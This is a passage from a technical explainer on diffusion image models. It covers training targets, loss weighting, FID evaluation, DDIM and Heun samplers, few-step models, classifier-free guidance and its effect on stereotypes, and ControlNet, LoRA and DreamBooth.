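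Kim (2026), in *Analyzing Learning-Dynamics Across Loss and Prediction Choices for Diffusion Models*, proved part of this argument as a theorem. Suppose the network's first layer compresses D numbers linearly into m. Later layers cannot recover the noise in the D − m lost directions, so each lost direction adds at least 1 to the squared error of a noise or velocity estimate. The first layer can still preserve clean images fully if they vary in no more than m directions. For a JiT that compressed 768 numbers into 128, the theorem gives a minimum squared error of 640/768, or 0.833, per number. Kim measured 0.834 for noise prediction.

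The theorem does not explain all the results. With the squeeze removed and longer training, the average errors in the clean estimate were much closer together, at 0.022 for clean prediction, 0.026 for velocity and 0.043 for noise, but the FIDs still differed widely, at 5.7, 140.6 and 330.6 respectively. Errors that grow during conversion explain some of the poor result for noise prediction, but Kim leaves the poor result for velocity largely unexplained.

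Other networks give a different ranking. In *Training Flow Matching* (2026), Gagneux, Martin and colleagues trained U-Nets on CIFAR-10 and on 64 by 64 photographs of faces, and velocity prediction did best on both. On CIFAR-10 it denoised better than the alternatives at every noise level. The U-Nets' skip connections probably explain much of the difference from JiT, since they carry the noise from input to output without passing it through a narrow layer. *HyperDiT* (2026) argues for velocity prediction even in a pixel transformer, on the grounds that a local direction is easier to infer than the finished image.

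*Rethinking the design space of Vanilla Pixel Diffusion Transformers* (2026) combines velocity and clean-data prediction. Its target includes more velocity in the directions where the data vary most and stays close to clean data elsewhere. In its text-to-image tests, larger models did best with more velocity in the target, which suggests that predicting noise hurts a model less when it has spare capacity.

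A builder can choose between predicting velocity and predicting clean data by comparing the size of a patch with the width of the network. In a typical latent transformer, a patch has 16 numbers and a token has 768 (*Just Align x*, 2026), so an established velocity recipe is a safe choice. Clean-data prediction is the better starting point for a plain transformer on large pixel patches. Latent spaces with many numbers per position raise the same problem as pixels, and *On the Diffusibility of High-Dimensional Latents* (2026) applies clean-data prediction there too.

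### Weighting the noise levels and scaling the network

The builder can choose the network's output separately from the quantity used to measure its error. In JiT, for example, the network outputs a clean image, but the loss is computed on velocities. On the straight line, the squared error in velocity is the squared error in the clean image divided by t². The squared error in the noise is the squared error in the clean image multiplied by the signal-to-noise ratio, (1 − t)²/t². Switching between these losses therefore only changes the weight given to each noise level, and a network of unlimited capacity would learn the same function from any of them.

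Real networks divide limited capacity between noise levels, so it matters how much weight the loss gives each level. In Kim's U-Net tests on CIFAR-10, a network that predicted the clean image had an FID of 11.79 when the loss compared clean images and 2.20 when it compared noise. The average error in the clean image barely changed, from 0.0540 to 0.0536. The improvement came from giving more weight to lightly noised samples, where the errors are small but visible.

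Gagneux and colleagues offer a statistical reason for this emphasis. When little noise is left, the noised sample almost determines the clean image, and the variance of the remaining uncertainty shrinks like t². Standard regression theory weights each observation in inverse proportion to its variance, which means 1/t² here. In their experiments, the velocity and noise losses, whose weights both grow this way, gave the best images, while weights of 1/t and 1/t³ did worse. An exception is Kim's heavily squeezed JiT, where clean-image prediction had its worst FID, 36.8, with the noise loss, compared with 20.1 with the velocity loss.

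Scaling deals with a related problem. With noise levels from 0.002 to 80, the raw input can be a hundred times larger in one training step than in the next, and neural networks train poorly on such inputs. If the network predicts noise, then at a sigma of 80 it also has to cancel the noise almost perfectly, because any mistake becomes 80 times larger in the clean estimate. Karras and colleagues therefore wrap the network F in fixed multipliers:

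D(x; sigma) = c_skip · x + c_out · F(c_in · x)

- c_in = 1/√(sigma² + s²) gives the input a variance of 1, where s is the standard deviation of the data.
- c_skip = s²/(sigma² + s²) sets how much of the input goes straight to the output.
- c_out = sigma · s/√(sigma² + s²) scales the network's contribution.

F also receives the noise level, as before. When the noise is faint, c_skip is close to 1 and the network only makes a small correction to its input. When the noise is heavy, c_skip is close to 0 and the network predicts nearly all of the clean image itself.

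In the two-number example, s is 1 and sigma is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, so c_in is 0.8, c_skip is 0.64 and c_out is 0.6. The noised sample on this scale is 0.625, so the input to the network is 0.5. To produce the estimate 0.804, the network must output (0.804 − 0.4)/0.6 = 0.674. This output is the negative of the velocity of a variance-preserving process, alpha · epsilon − sigma · x_0. *Improved Techniques for Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Diffusion ODEs* (2023) shows that this relationship holds in general, so Karras-style scaling is a form of velocity prediction.

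Finally, Karras and colleagues multiply the loss by 1/c_out², so that every noise level starts training with the same average loss. Scaling alone made little difference to FID in most of their tests, although it cut FID from 41.62 to 3.39 for one unstable configuration on 64 by 64 faces. The larger and more consistent gain came from adding the new weights and concentrating training on the middle noise levels. On CIFAR-10 without class labels, this lowered FID from 2.29 to 2.05 for the variance-preserving model and from 3.10 to 1.99 for the variance-exploding model.

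### Judging the result

The training loss is hard to interpret by itself because even a perfect denoiser makes errors. For the two-number dataset at step 207, the lowest possible average squared error in the predicted noise is 0.47, while a network that always predicts zero has an error of 1. Nobody knows the lowest possible value for photographs.

Before training, the builder sets aside some examples, a few thousand if the dataset allows. During training, the computer measures the loss on these held-out examples and on an equal number of training examples, separately at each of several noise levels. It uses the same noise draws every time so that small changes are visible. If both losses are high at one noise level, the loss weighting or the training target may be unsuitable for that level. If the training loss keeps falling while the held-out loss rises, the network has begun to fit particular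 examples.

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) measured the loss on small greyscale photographs of faces at a single noise level, a sigma of about 0.14. At first the losses on training and held-out faces were almost identical. After a time that depended on the size of the training set, the held-out loss began to rise while the training loss kept falling. Averaging over all noise levels could have hidden this difference.

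Denoising accuracy doesn't guarantee good pictures, as Kim's JiT results show, so builders also measure FID. The computer passes real and generated images, usually 50,000 of the latter, through Inception, an older image classifier, and records 2,048 features of each image. It then computes the mean m and the covariance matrix C of the features for the real (r) and generated (g) sets, and compares them:

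FID = |m_r − m_g|² + trace( C_r + C_g − 2 (C_r C_g)^½ )

With a single feature, this reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. It depends on nothing else about the distributions. Suppose the feature is the number itself in the two-number dataset, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A model that returned pure Gaussian noise would score a perfect 0, although it would almost never produce −1 or +1. Inception's features make such a failure unlikely for pictures, but FID can still miss rare defects, and it doesn't measure whether a picture matches its prompt. Scores also depend on the number of samples and on the reference images, so they are comparable only when both are the same.

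FID also does not detect copying. A model that returned its training set would score 0 against that set, which is the usual reference. Ho and colleagues' model scored 3.17 against its training images and 5.24 against the test images. Using held-out images as the reference does not solve the problem, because copies of training images have nearly the same overall statistics as other real images. Bonnaire and colleagues measured FID against held-out faces, and it stayed flat while the share of copied samples rose from zero.

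This makes FID a risky signal for deciding when to stop training. Li and He stopped training their largest models at around 320 passes through the data, when FID began to get worse, but a model can start copying without FID getting worse. Held-out loss was an earlier warning sign in Bonnaire and colleagues' experiments, where a gap between it and the training loss consistently opened before the first copies appeared.

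## Generating samples by reversing the noise

The sampler sets the noise levels at which the trained denoising network runs and how each of the network's estimates is used. The builder can change the sampler without retraining the network. Running the network accounts for nearly all the computation in sampling, so researchers measure speed in network evaluations per picture.

### Two equations that run backwards

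Noising follows an equation of the form dx = f(x, t) dt + g(t) dw, where f is the predictable part of the change and g sets the strength of the noise. In the variance-preserving process, f is −½ beta(t) x and g² is beta(t). *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* applies a mathematical result from 1982, which says that the reverse of such a process has the same form:

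dx = [ f(x, t) − g(t)² s(x, t) ] dt + g(t) dw

Here s is the score, and time runs from noise to data, so dt is negative. The paper also gives an equation with no random term, called the probability-flow equation:

dx = [ f(x, t) − ½ g(t)² s(x, t) ] dt

A single sample takes a different path under each equation, but at every time the samples as a whole have the same distribution.

Noise moves samples from crowded regions to sparse ones. It changes the density just as if every sample moved down the slope of the log-density at velocity −½ g² s. The probability-flow equation replaces the noise with this movement, and running it backwards moves the samples up the slope. The stochastic equation adds fresh noise on the way back, which spreads the samples again, so that equation needs another ½ g² s to compensate. The builder chose f and g, so the only unknown in either equation is the score s, which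 the denoiser supplies as −epsilon_θ/sigma.

### Small random steps

Ho and colleagues sample as follows:

1. Draw x_1000 from pure Gaussian noise.
2. Give x_t and t to the network, which returns the noise estimate epsilon_θ.
3. Compute ( x_t − (beta_t / sigma_t) · epsilon_θ ) / √(1 − beta_t).
4. Add fresh noise with variance beta_t, except at the last step.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the next lower t.

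Each step moves the sample slightly towards the data and then adds much larger random noise. In the two-number dataset, for example, a sample at 0.5 on step 207 moves to 0.503 and then receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.065.

This procedure takes 1,000 evaluations. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, reported that making 50,000 pictures of 32 by 32 pixels this way took about 20 hours on one graphics card, while a generative adversarial network needed less than a minute. (This is Jiaming Song, not the Yang Song of the score-based work.)

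### The DDIM step

Jiaming Song's group noticed that the training loss depends only on how each x_t relates to x_0, not on the chain of steps between them. A sampler can therefore skip noise levels. Their method, DDIM, computes the clean estimate D and then mixes it with the estimated noise at the next level's proportions:

x_next = alpha_next · D + sigma_next · epsilon_θ

This sampler adds no fresh noise and needs one model evaluation per step. Suppose the sample is at 0.5, with alpha = 0.8 and sigma = 0.6, and the next level is alpha = 0.95 and sigma = 0.312, about 110 steps further on in the linear schedule.

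- First step: the clean estimate is tanh(0.4/0.36) = 0.804 and the noise estimate is −0.239. The new sample is 0.95 × 0.804 − 0.312 × 0.239 = 0.690.
- Second step: the clean estimate is now tanh(0.95 × 0.690/0.0975), which is 1.000 to three decimals. The last level has alpha = 1 and sigma = 0, so the sampler returns 1.000.

Jumping straight from 0.5 to the last level would have returned 0.804, which is not in the data.

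Random steps work badly with such jumps. If a sample is 0.5 at the first level, there is a 9.8% chance that the original was −1, so the true distribution at the next level has two peaks. The random sampler uses a single bell curve instead. With the smaller of the two noise variances that Ho and colleagues considered, this curve is centred at 0.73 with a standard deviation of 0.28, and only about 0.5% of samples cross to the negative side. With the larger variance, the added noise would have a standard deviation of 0.54, but the noise at that level should have a standard deviation of only 0.312, so the result would be too noisy.

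Song and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10, using one trained network throughout (FID scores):

| Evaluations | DDIM | Random, smaller variance | Random, larger variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.36 | 41.07 | 367.43 |
| 20 | 6.84 | 18.36 | 133.37 |
| 100 | 4.16 | 5.78 | 9.99 |
| 1,000 | 4.04 | 4.73 | 3.17 |

DDIM scores clearly better at up to 100 evaluations, but the best score overall takes 1,000 random steps. With DDIM, the same starting noise also gives much the same picture in 20 steps as in 1,000, apart from details, so a user can preview a picture with a few steps and then rerun it with more.

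### Second-order solvers

Dividing each sample by alpha and using sigma/alpha as the time variable turns DDIM into Euler's method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation numerically. Euler's method takes each step in a straight line, using the slope at the start of the step. Heun's method, which Karras and colleagues use, takes a trial Euler step, evaluates the slope there too, and then redoes the step from its starting point with the average of the two slopes. Halving the step size reduces the error of one Euler step about fourfold and that of one Heun step about eightfold.

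In one dimension, samples that follow the probability-flow equation never overtake one another, so the two-number dataset has an exact answer to compare with. The sample at 0.5 should arrive at 0.780 at the next level. DDIM gives 0.690, which is 0.090 too low. Heun's method gives 0.809, an error of 0.028, but uses two evaluations. Two half-sized DDIM steps also use two evaluations and give 0.755, an error of 0.025. Although Heun's method is the better solver, it has no advantage here because the path bends sharply and the steps are long.

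Real models show the same pattern. In *PixelDiT2* (2026), Heun's method had a better FID than Euler's with 100 evaluations (1.50 against 1.54) but a worse one with 50 (1.76 against 1.72). *Covariance-aware sampling for Diffusion Models* (2026) found in an experiment on CIFAR-10 that DDIM beat both Heun's method and DPM-Solver++, another second-order solver, at equal numbers of evaluations.

The gains were larger in 2022, when the usual samplers also spaced their steps poorly. Karras and colleagues combined Heun's method with better noise levels and a straighter path, and reached near-best quality on three existing models with 3.2, 7.3 and 300 times fewer evaluations. After they improved the training as well, their CIFAR-10 model had an FID of 1.97 with 35 evaluations, from 18 Heun steps that each take two evaluations except the last, which takes one.

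### What added randomness corrects

Each step starts from the previous step's result, so errors accumulate, and a deterministic sampler has no way to remove them. If a sample drifts to a value that is improbable at its noise level, the denoiser receives an input unlike those it was trained on, and its next estimate may be worse.

Fresh noise covers up part of the drift, and the denoising that follows pulls the sample back towards probable values. "Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations" tested this by following each ordinary step with a corrector, which makes a small denoising move and adds fresh noise at the same noise level. For a variance-exploding model on CIFAR-10, 2,000 deterministic steps gave an FID of 10.54. Using the same 2,000 evaluations for 1,000 steps and 1,000 corrections gave 3.51. For a variance-preserving model, FID improved only from 3.23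 to 3.06.

Karras and colleagues built a sampler that raises the noise level slightly before each Heun step. It improved the FID of an existing 64 by 64 ImageNet model from 2.07 to 1.55, but they had to tune its settings separately for each model. The benefit shrank as the denoisers improved. With their own CIFAR-10 model, any added noise made the results worse, while their ImageNet model still gained from a little. These results are a reason to start with a deterministic sampler and then test whether adding noise helps.

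### Training a model to need only a few steps

A better solver still has to follow a curved path. Few-step models avoid this by learning to make long jumps.

A consistency model learns to go from any point on a probability-flow path directly to the path's clean end. Training compares the network's outputs at two neighbouring points on a path and penalises any difference. At zero noise, the output must equal the input, so the correct answer spreads from the clean end of the path to the noisy end. The points can come from a trained diffusion model, called the teacher, or from training examples with added noise.

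MeanFlow, from *Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling* (2025), learns the average velocity u between two times r and t, where flow matching learns the velocity v at one instant. Multiplying u by the length of the interval gives the distance travelled, so one evaluation covers the whole path from noise at t = 1 to data at t = 0:

x_0 = x_1 − u(x_1, 0, 1)

Suppose the noise value is 0.3 in the two-number dataset. The velocity at that instant is 0.3, because the average of the data is 0, so a single ordinary step lands on 0. The exact path from 0.3 ends at +1, so the average velocity is −0.7, and a single step lands on 0.3 + 0.7 = 1. Computing such averages by following complete paths would make training slow. Differentiating (t − r) · u with respect to t gives a shortcut:

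u = v − (t − r) · du/dt

The training program can compute epsilon − x_0, which equals v on average, and can compute du/dt from the network, so it uses the right-hand side as the training target.

Distillation trains a student network to imitate a teacher. *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach* (Xu and Wang, 2026) divides the teacher's path into three equal parts and trains the student to cross each in one evaluation. It then drops the teacher, runs all three steps in sequence and trains the student adversarially against a second network. Imitation alone gave an FID of 5.23, and this refinement lowered it to 1.11. The second network used features from a model trained to match a separate image-recognition network. With features from an ordinary diffusion model, the refinement failed and FID stayed above 8.

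Other methods don't use a path. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes W-Flow, which compares a batch of generated pictures with a batch of real ones and calculates how to turn one batch into the other with the least total change. It then gives each generated picture a target slightly closer to the real pictures assigned to it, with a correction that keeps the generated pictures from clustering. If a generator's outputs cluster around 0 in the two-number dataset, about half of them must move to −1 and half to +1, so an average is no longer the best answer.

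Park, Kim and colleagues (*Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?*, 2026) first train a network to denoise at a single, heavy noise level. They then give it pure noise and train it with a similar batch comparison. This took about a sixteenth of W-Flow's training computation and gave a better FID.

### Few-step results in 2026

The usual benchmark is generating 256 by 256 pixel ImageNet pictures, each from one of 1,000 labels. Many-step models often evaluate the network twice per step to apply guidance, so 250 steps require 500 evaluations.

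| Model | Evaluations | FID |
|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL/2, a diffusion transformer from 2023 | 500 | 2.27 |
| GenFirst, a many-step model from 2026 | 500 | 0.97 |
| iCT, a consistency model | 1 | 34.24 |
| MeanFlow | 1 | 3.43 |
| MeanFlow | 2 | 2.20 |
| Improved MeanFlow | 1 | 1.72 |
| W-Flow | 1 | 1.29 |
| Park and colleagues | 1 | 1.19 |
| Xu and Wang | 2 | 1.15 |
| Xu and Wang | 3 | 1.11 |

The consistency model scored poorly only on this harder dataset. On CIFAR-10, iCT had an FID of 2.83 in one step, slightly better than MeanFlow's 2.92. MeanFlow's later gains came from changes to its training and network. In tests on a smaller model, *Improved Mean Flows* (2025) lowered FID from 6.17 to 5.68 with a better training objective, and to 4.09 by changing how the network receives the guidance settings and other conditions.

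FID gaps of a few hundredths mean little, since W-Flow's score rose from 1.29 to 1.33 when Park and colleagues recomputed the scores with one program. They also averaged the same kind of distance over five image-recognition networks. W-Flow has a better FID than JiT, Li and He's pixel model, which scored 1.88 with 200 evaluations, but JiT has the better five-network average, at 8.69 against 11.07. Park and colleagues' own model beats both on that average, at 7.10, so its lead doesn't depend on one choice of features.

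*Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) reaches an even lower FID, 0.72 in one step, by using the Fréchet distance itself as the training loss. A model trained on the test measure should do well on it, and the paper warns that FID can rank pictures wrongly. Most of the best one-step methods also use pretrained image-recognition networks for an auxiliary training loss. Without such a loss, the best FID is 1.6, from *Scalable Beckmann Maps Improve One-step Generation* (2026).

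Few-step models now score nearly as well as many-step models on this benchmark, but it doesn't test long written prompts. Adding steps may not help a weak few-step model much. *SubFlow* (2026) ran a small MeanFlow model with 1 to 128 steps. FID improved from 6.17 to 5.46 at two steps, then slowly worsened to 5.69. Recall, the share of real pictures that resemble something the model generates, fell from 43% to 38%, so the extra steps made the output less varied.

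### Signs of failure

| What the pictures look like | Usual cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred or half-formed | Too few steps, so the result is still partly an average | More steps, or a model trained for few |
| Grainy | More noise added than the next level allows | A deterministic sampler |
| Oversaturated colours | Too much added noise, or too high a guidance scale | Add noise only at middle levels, or lower the scale |
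| Smooth, with fine detail missing | Repeated adding and removing of noise | Less added noise |
| Distorted shapes or shifted colours | Errors accumulated over many steps | Smaller steps, or a little added noise |
| Repeated structure, such as a second head | A picture much larger than those used in training | Generate at the training size, then enlarge |

Karras and colleagues saw oversaturation and loss of detail when they added too much noise. They suspect denoisers remove slightly too much noise each time, because training with squared error favours averages. They restored some of the detail by making the added noise slightly stronger than the formula requires.

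To find out whether a defect in an image comes from the sampler or the denoiser, the builder can rerun a deterministic sampler from the same starting noise with twice as many steps. If the defect disappears, the original steps were too large. If the image barely changes, the problem is probably in the denoiser or its training.

### From a picture back to its noise

The probability-flow equation has no random term, so a computer can also run it from a clean picture to noise, which is called inversion. The DDIM formula stays the same, but each step goes to a noisier level. Running the sampler from the recovered noise should then rebuild the picture. Editors use inversion to alter real photographs, for example by blending the noise of two pictures to get a plausible picture between them. Some watermarks are patterns in the starting noise, and a detector finds them by inverting the picture.

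In theory, the recovered noise depends only on the picture, the noising process and the data distribution, so two perfect networks trained on the same data would recover the same noise. The two-number dataset is an exception because every positive noise value leads to +1, so the exact original value cannot be recovered from the result.

Long steps make inversion inaccurate. In the worked example, the first DDIM step takes the sample from 0.5 to 0.690. Inverting that step back to the noisier level gives 0.299 instead of 0.5, because the original step used the noise estimate at 0.5 (−0.239), while the inverse step uses the estimate at 0.690 (−0.834).

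Song and colleagues inverted CIFAR-10 test pictures and then rebuilt them, using the same number of steps each way. The typical error was about 30 brightness levels out of 255 with 10 steps, about 8 with 100 steps, and about 3 with 1,000 steps. Inverting a picture made by a random sampler also gives a noise value, but not the one that sampler started from.

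## Making the output follow a prompt, a layout or a preference

A sampler that uses only the denoiser can return any plausible picture. To get a particular kind of picture, the builder gives the network a prompt and usually amplifies the prompt's effect during sampling. Further training can make the output follow requirements that are hard to put into words, such as an exact pose or a general preference for attractive pictures.

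### How a prompt enters the network

A text encoder first turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word). Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses the text encoder of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. This encoder accepts at most 77 tokens, so any text past that limit has no effect. Newer models often use a large language model as the encoder.

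The denoiser receives these vectors through cross-attention layers. Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Diffusion*, give the standard formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax( QKᵀ / √d ) V

Each position in the picture supplies a query (a row of Q), and each token supplies a key (a row of K) and a value (a row of V). The product QKᵀ/√d, where d is the number of entries in a query, scores how well each query matches each key, and softmax turns each position's scores into weights that add up to 1. The position then receives the weighted average of the values. With the prompt "red cup", a position that scores 0 for "red" and 2 for "cup" gives a weight of 12% to "red" and 88% to "cup". Stable Diffusion 3 and many later transformers instead put text and image tokens in one sequence, where each token can attend to all the others.

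Training hardly changes when captions are added. Each picture comes with a caption c, the network estimates the noise as epsilon_θ(x_t, t, c), and the loss is still the squared error. The network learns to use the caption because the caption improves its estimate, mostly when heavy noise hides the picture.

### From Bayes' rule to guidance

Conditioning alone often works badly. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, note that even large models then tend to produce incoherent pictures that don't match the prompt, for reasons that remain unclear. Guidance strengthens the prompt during sampling. It starts from Bayes' rule:

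p(x_t | c) = p(x_t) · p(c | x_t) / p(c)

Taking logarithms and then gradients removes p(c), which does not depend on x_t:

∇ log p(x_t | c) = ∇ log p(x_t) + ∇ log p(c | x_t)

The last term points towards pictures that fit the label c better. In classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol popularised in 2021, a separate classifier supplies this term and the sampler multiplies it by a number w. The classifier has to work on noisy pictures, and building one for every written prompt is impractical.

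Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans removed the classifier by rearranging the equation. The last term equals the conditional score minus the unconditional score, and a diffusion model can estimate both. In terms of noise estimates, classifier-free guidance is

epsilon_w = epsilon_θ(x_t, t, ∅) + w · [ epsilon_θ(x_t, t, c) − epsilon_θ(x_t, t, ∅) ]

where ∅ is an empty prompt and w is the guidance scale. One network can make both predictions if training leaves out the caption 10 to 20% of the time. At w = 0 the sampler ignores the prompt, at w = 1 it uses the ordinary conditional estimate, and above 1 it extrapolates. A common setting for Stable Diffusion is 7.5. (Some papers define w as one less.) Each guided step normally needs two network evaluations. Users can also replace the empty prompt with a negative prompt, a description of what to avoid, such as nudity.

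### A worked example

In the two-number dataset, a label would leave only one possible answer, so guidance needs another example. Suppose the numbers in a dataset follow N(0, 4), a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 4, and those with a certain label follow N(2, 1). With no noise left, the unconditional score is −x/4 and the conditional score is −(x − 2). At w = 3 they combine to

−x/4 + 3 · [ −(x − 2) + x/4 ] = 6 − 2.5x

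A bell curve with mean m and variance v has the score (m − x)/v, so the result is the score of a bell curve with variance 1/2.5 = 0.4 and mean 6/2.5 = 2.4. At w = 7.5, the same calculation gives a mean of 2.55 and a variance of 0.17.

This narrower curve is called the tilted distribution. *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) writes it as

p(x | c) · [ p(x | c) / p(x) ]^(w − 1)

up to a constant. The ratio favours numbers that are much more common with the label than without it. As w grows, the mean approaches 2.67, the number a classifier would most confidently assign to the label, although the typical labelled number is 2.

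### What a guided sampler actually returns

Bradley and Nakkiran proved that guided samplers do not, in general, draw from the tilted distribution, though they are often described that way. At each noise level, the combined score is correct for the distribution made by tilting the two noised distributions. Adding noise to a tilted distribution gives a different result, so the guided scores at successive levels don't belong to one noising process.

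Bradley and Nakkiran solved the sampling equations exactly for bell curves. Applying their method to the example, with x = x_0 + sigma · epsilon, gives:

| Distribution | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled data (w = 1) | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Tilted, w = 3 | 2.40 | 0.40 |
| Random sampler, w = 3 | 2.63 | 0.27 |
| Deterministic sampler, w = 3 | 3.00 | 0.06 |
| Deterministic sampler, w = 3 only when sigma is below 1 | 2.29 | 0.39 |
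| Tilted, w = 7.5 | 2.55 | 0.17 |
| Deterministic sampler, w = 7.5 | 2.88 | 0.0001 |

Half the labelled numbers are below 2, but the deterministic sampler at w = 3 returns a number that low only about three times in 100,000. Most of the overshoot comes from the early, noisier steps. The two scores are equal at 2.67 with no noise but at 5.33 when sigma = 2, so guidance pushes samples much further to the right at that noise level.

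Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derived the general result for deterministic samplers. The density is the tilted one multiplied by

exp( −½ w(w − 1) ∫ g² |s(x | c) − s(x)|² dt )

where g is the strength of the noise in the forward process and the integral follows the sample's path. Samples become less likely if their paths cross regions where the conditional score s(x | c) and the unconditional score s(x) disagree. *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* also cites a proof that guidance recovers the correct conditional distribution in the limit of infinitely many dimensions, so a one-dimensional example may exaggerate the problem.

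Some later samplers add correction steps to reach the tilted distribution. *Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance* (2025) instead starts from a weakly guided sample, then repeatedly adds noise and removes it with guidance. But the tilted distribution may not be the right target, since with perfect denoisers, w = 1 would already match the distribution of the labelled data. Guidance presumably helps real models by making up for their errors.

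### Guiding only at some noise levels

From the table, it seems better to switch guidance off while the noise is heavy. Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024) tested this on 512 by 512 ImageNet pictures in *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*. When they guided every step, their largest model had its best FID, 1.81, at w = 1.2. When they guided only the 6 of 32 steps with sigma between 0.19 and 1.61, they could raise w to 2.0, and FID improved to 1.40. Limiting guidance also improved a diffusion transformer's FID from 3.04 to 2.40. Most of the gain came from greater variety, with little change in the quality of individual pictures.

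Guidance at heavy noise pushed the pictures for each prompt towards a few similar compositions. At light noise it made little difference, so skipping it there mainly saves computation. To choose the range of noise levels where guidance is applied, a builder can first find the upper limit, keeping guidance on at all lower levels, and then raise the lower limit.

Jiang and Ma vary the guidance scale w continuously instead. In a variance-preserving process, constant guidance gives the noisiest steps far more weight, because beta(t) varies about a hundredfold. They divide the extra guidance, w − 1, by beta(t) and reduce it near both ends of the process. On three Stable Diffusion versions, this reduced oversaturation at high guidance scales and gave a better balance between variety and quality.

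### Oversaturation and stereotypes

The extrapolation causes oversaturated colours. Suppose pixel values run from −1 to 1, and the clean estimate for a red value is 0.5 without the prompt and 0.8 with it. At w = 7.5, the guided estimate is 0.5 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.75, far above the maximum of 1. Strong guidance can also make copying of training pictures more likely.

Guidance can exaggerate social stereotypes in the same way. Suppose that without guidance, 80% of a model's pictures of surgeons show men, compared with half of its unprompted pictures of people. The odds that a picture shows a man are then 4 to 1 with the prompt and 1 to 1 without it. Tilting at w = 3 raises the prompted odds to 4³ = 64 to 1, so 98.5% of the surgeons are men. If 80% of the unprompted pictures also showed men, the share of male surgeons would stay at 80%, because guidance strengthens only what distinguishes prompted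 pictures from unprompted ones.

The outputs of real models also change with the guidance scale. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) generated faces for 33 occupations at five scales, using Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2. The share of women shifted mainly at the lower scales, but some occupations were extremely skewed even within the recommended range of 3 to 5. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that a correction made at one scale may fail at another, so an audit should cover the whole range users can select.

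Guidance can also change attributes the user wanted to keep. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) edited medical images to change the patient's apparent race, then measured how well classifiers could detect each attribute, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Raising the guidance weight w from 1 to 2.5 increased the score for race from 65.4 to 86.1, as intended, but also increased the score for the medical finding from 90.4 to 99.2. Using a weight of 2.5 for race and 1 for the other attributes gave 89.5 for race and 88.4 for the finding.

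The number of sampling steps can also change how strongly a model reproduces a pattern in its training data. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) trained a model on handwritten digits in which colour and digit usually went together. Few steps weakened this link and many strengthened it, although the digits looked about equally good. At a guidance strength of w = 12, the expected colours became more common for digits 0 to 5 but less common for 6 to 9, so guidance doesn't amplify every pattern.

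Stereotypes also differ between versions of a model at the same guidance scale. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 pictures of 20 occupations with four Stable Diffusion versions, all at w = 7.5, and used a program to classify apparent gender. Men appeared in 77.0% of the pictures from version 1.5, 81.0% from SDXL and 70.1% from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Even in occupations where most US workers are women, 57.6% of the pictures showed men. The average share of women was 20 to 31 percentage points below US workforce figures, depending on the version. Women make up 48% of US scientists but at most 18% of those in the pictures. The share of people classified as white rose from 56.7% in version 1.5 to 62.0% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

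The program agreed with a human reviewer on 48 of 50 pictures, so classification errors are unlikely to explain such large gaps. However, Gupta and Brown ran every model at 512 by 512 pixels, which may have affected the comparison between versions because SDXL and version 3 were built for twice that width. OpenAI's GPT-image-1, released in 2025, showed men in 68.5% of pictures for five strongly stereotyped occupations, compared with 84.5% for the Stable Diffusion models. That test used only 100 pictures and one prompt wording.

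Asking for diversity in the prompt has uneven effects. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), it raised the share of women among software engineers in FLUX.1-dev's pictures from 0% to 43%, but the nurses remained 100% women. In Grok-2's pictures, chief executives went from 0% to 100% women, which is just as uniform. Each percentage is based on about ten pictures, so only changes this large mean much.

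### Adding layouts, styles and personal subjects

Words are a poor way to specify the exact position of an arm. ControlNet, which Lvmin Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a second input, such as an outline, a depth map or a stick figure. The builder freezes the original network and trains a copy of some of its blocks. If F is an original block, F′ its copy and m the map, the new output is

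y = F(x) + Z₂( F′( x + Z₁(m) ) )

Z₁ and Z₂ are small layers whose weights start at zero, so at first the model works exactly as before. They can still learn, because the gradient for a weight depends on the layer's input, which isn't zero. Wei and colleagues also describe other designs, including GLIGEN, which adds new trainable layers to a frozen model, and Uni-ControlNet, which combines several kinds of map in one system.

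Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheap way to teach a style or subject. Full fine-tuning changes every number in a weight matrix W. LoRA keeps W fixed and learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W is 768 by 768, it has 589,824 numbers. With a rank of 8, B is 768 by 8 and A is 8 by 768, so together they have 12,288 numbers, 48 times fewer. B starts at zero, so here too training begins from the original model. Users can share the adapter file by itself, scale its effect up or down, or combine several adapters, although combined adapters can interfere with one another.

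Personalisation teaches a model a specific subject from a few photographs. DreamBooth, from Nataniel Ruiz and colleagues at Google (2022), fine-tunes the network on three to five pictures with captions such as "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare token. Training on so few examples can make the model worse at generating other dogs, so the training set also includes pictures of ordinary dogs generated by the original model. Textual inversion, also from 2022, leaves the network unchanged and learns only the vector for a new token. This vector takes up very little storage, but the images are usually less faithful to the subject than DreamBooth's. Either method can also learn a real person's face.

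### Editing an existing picture

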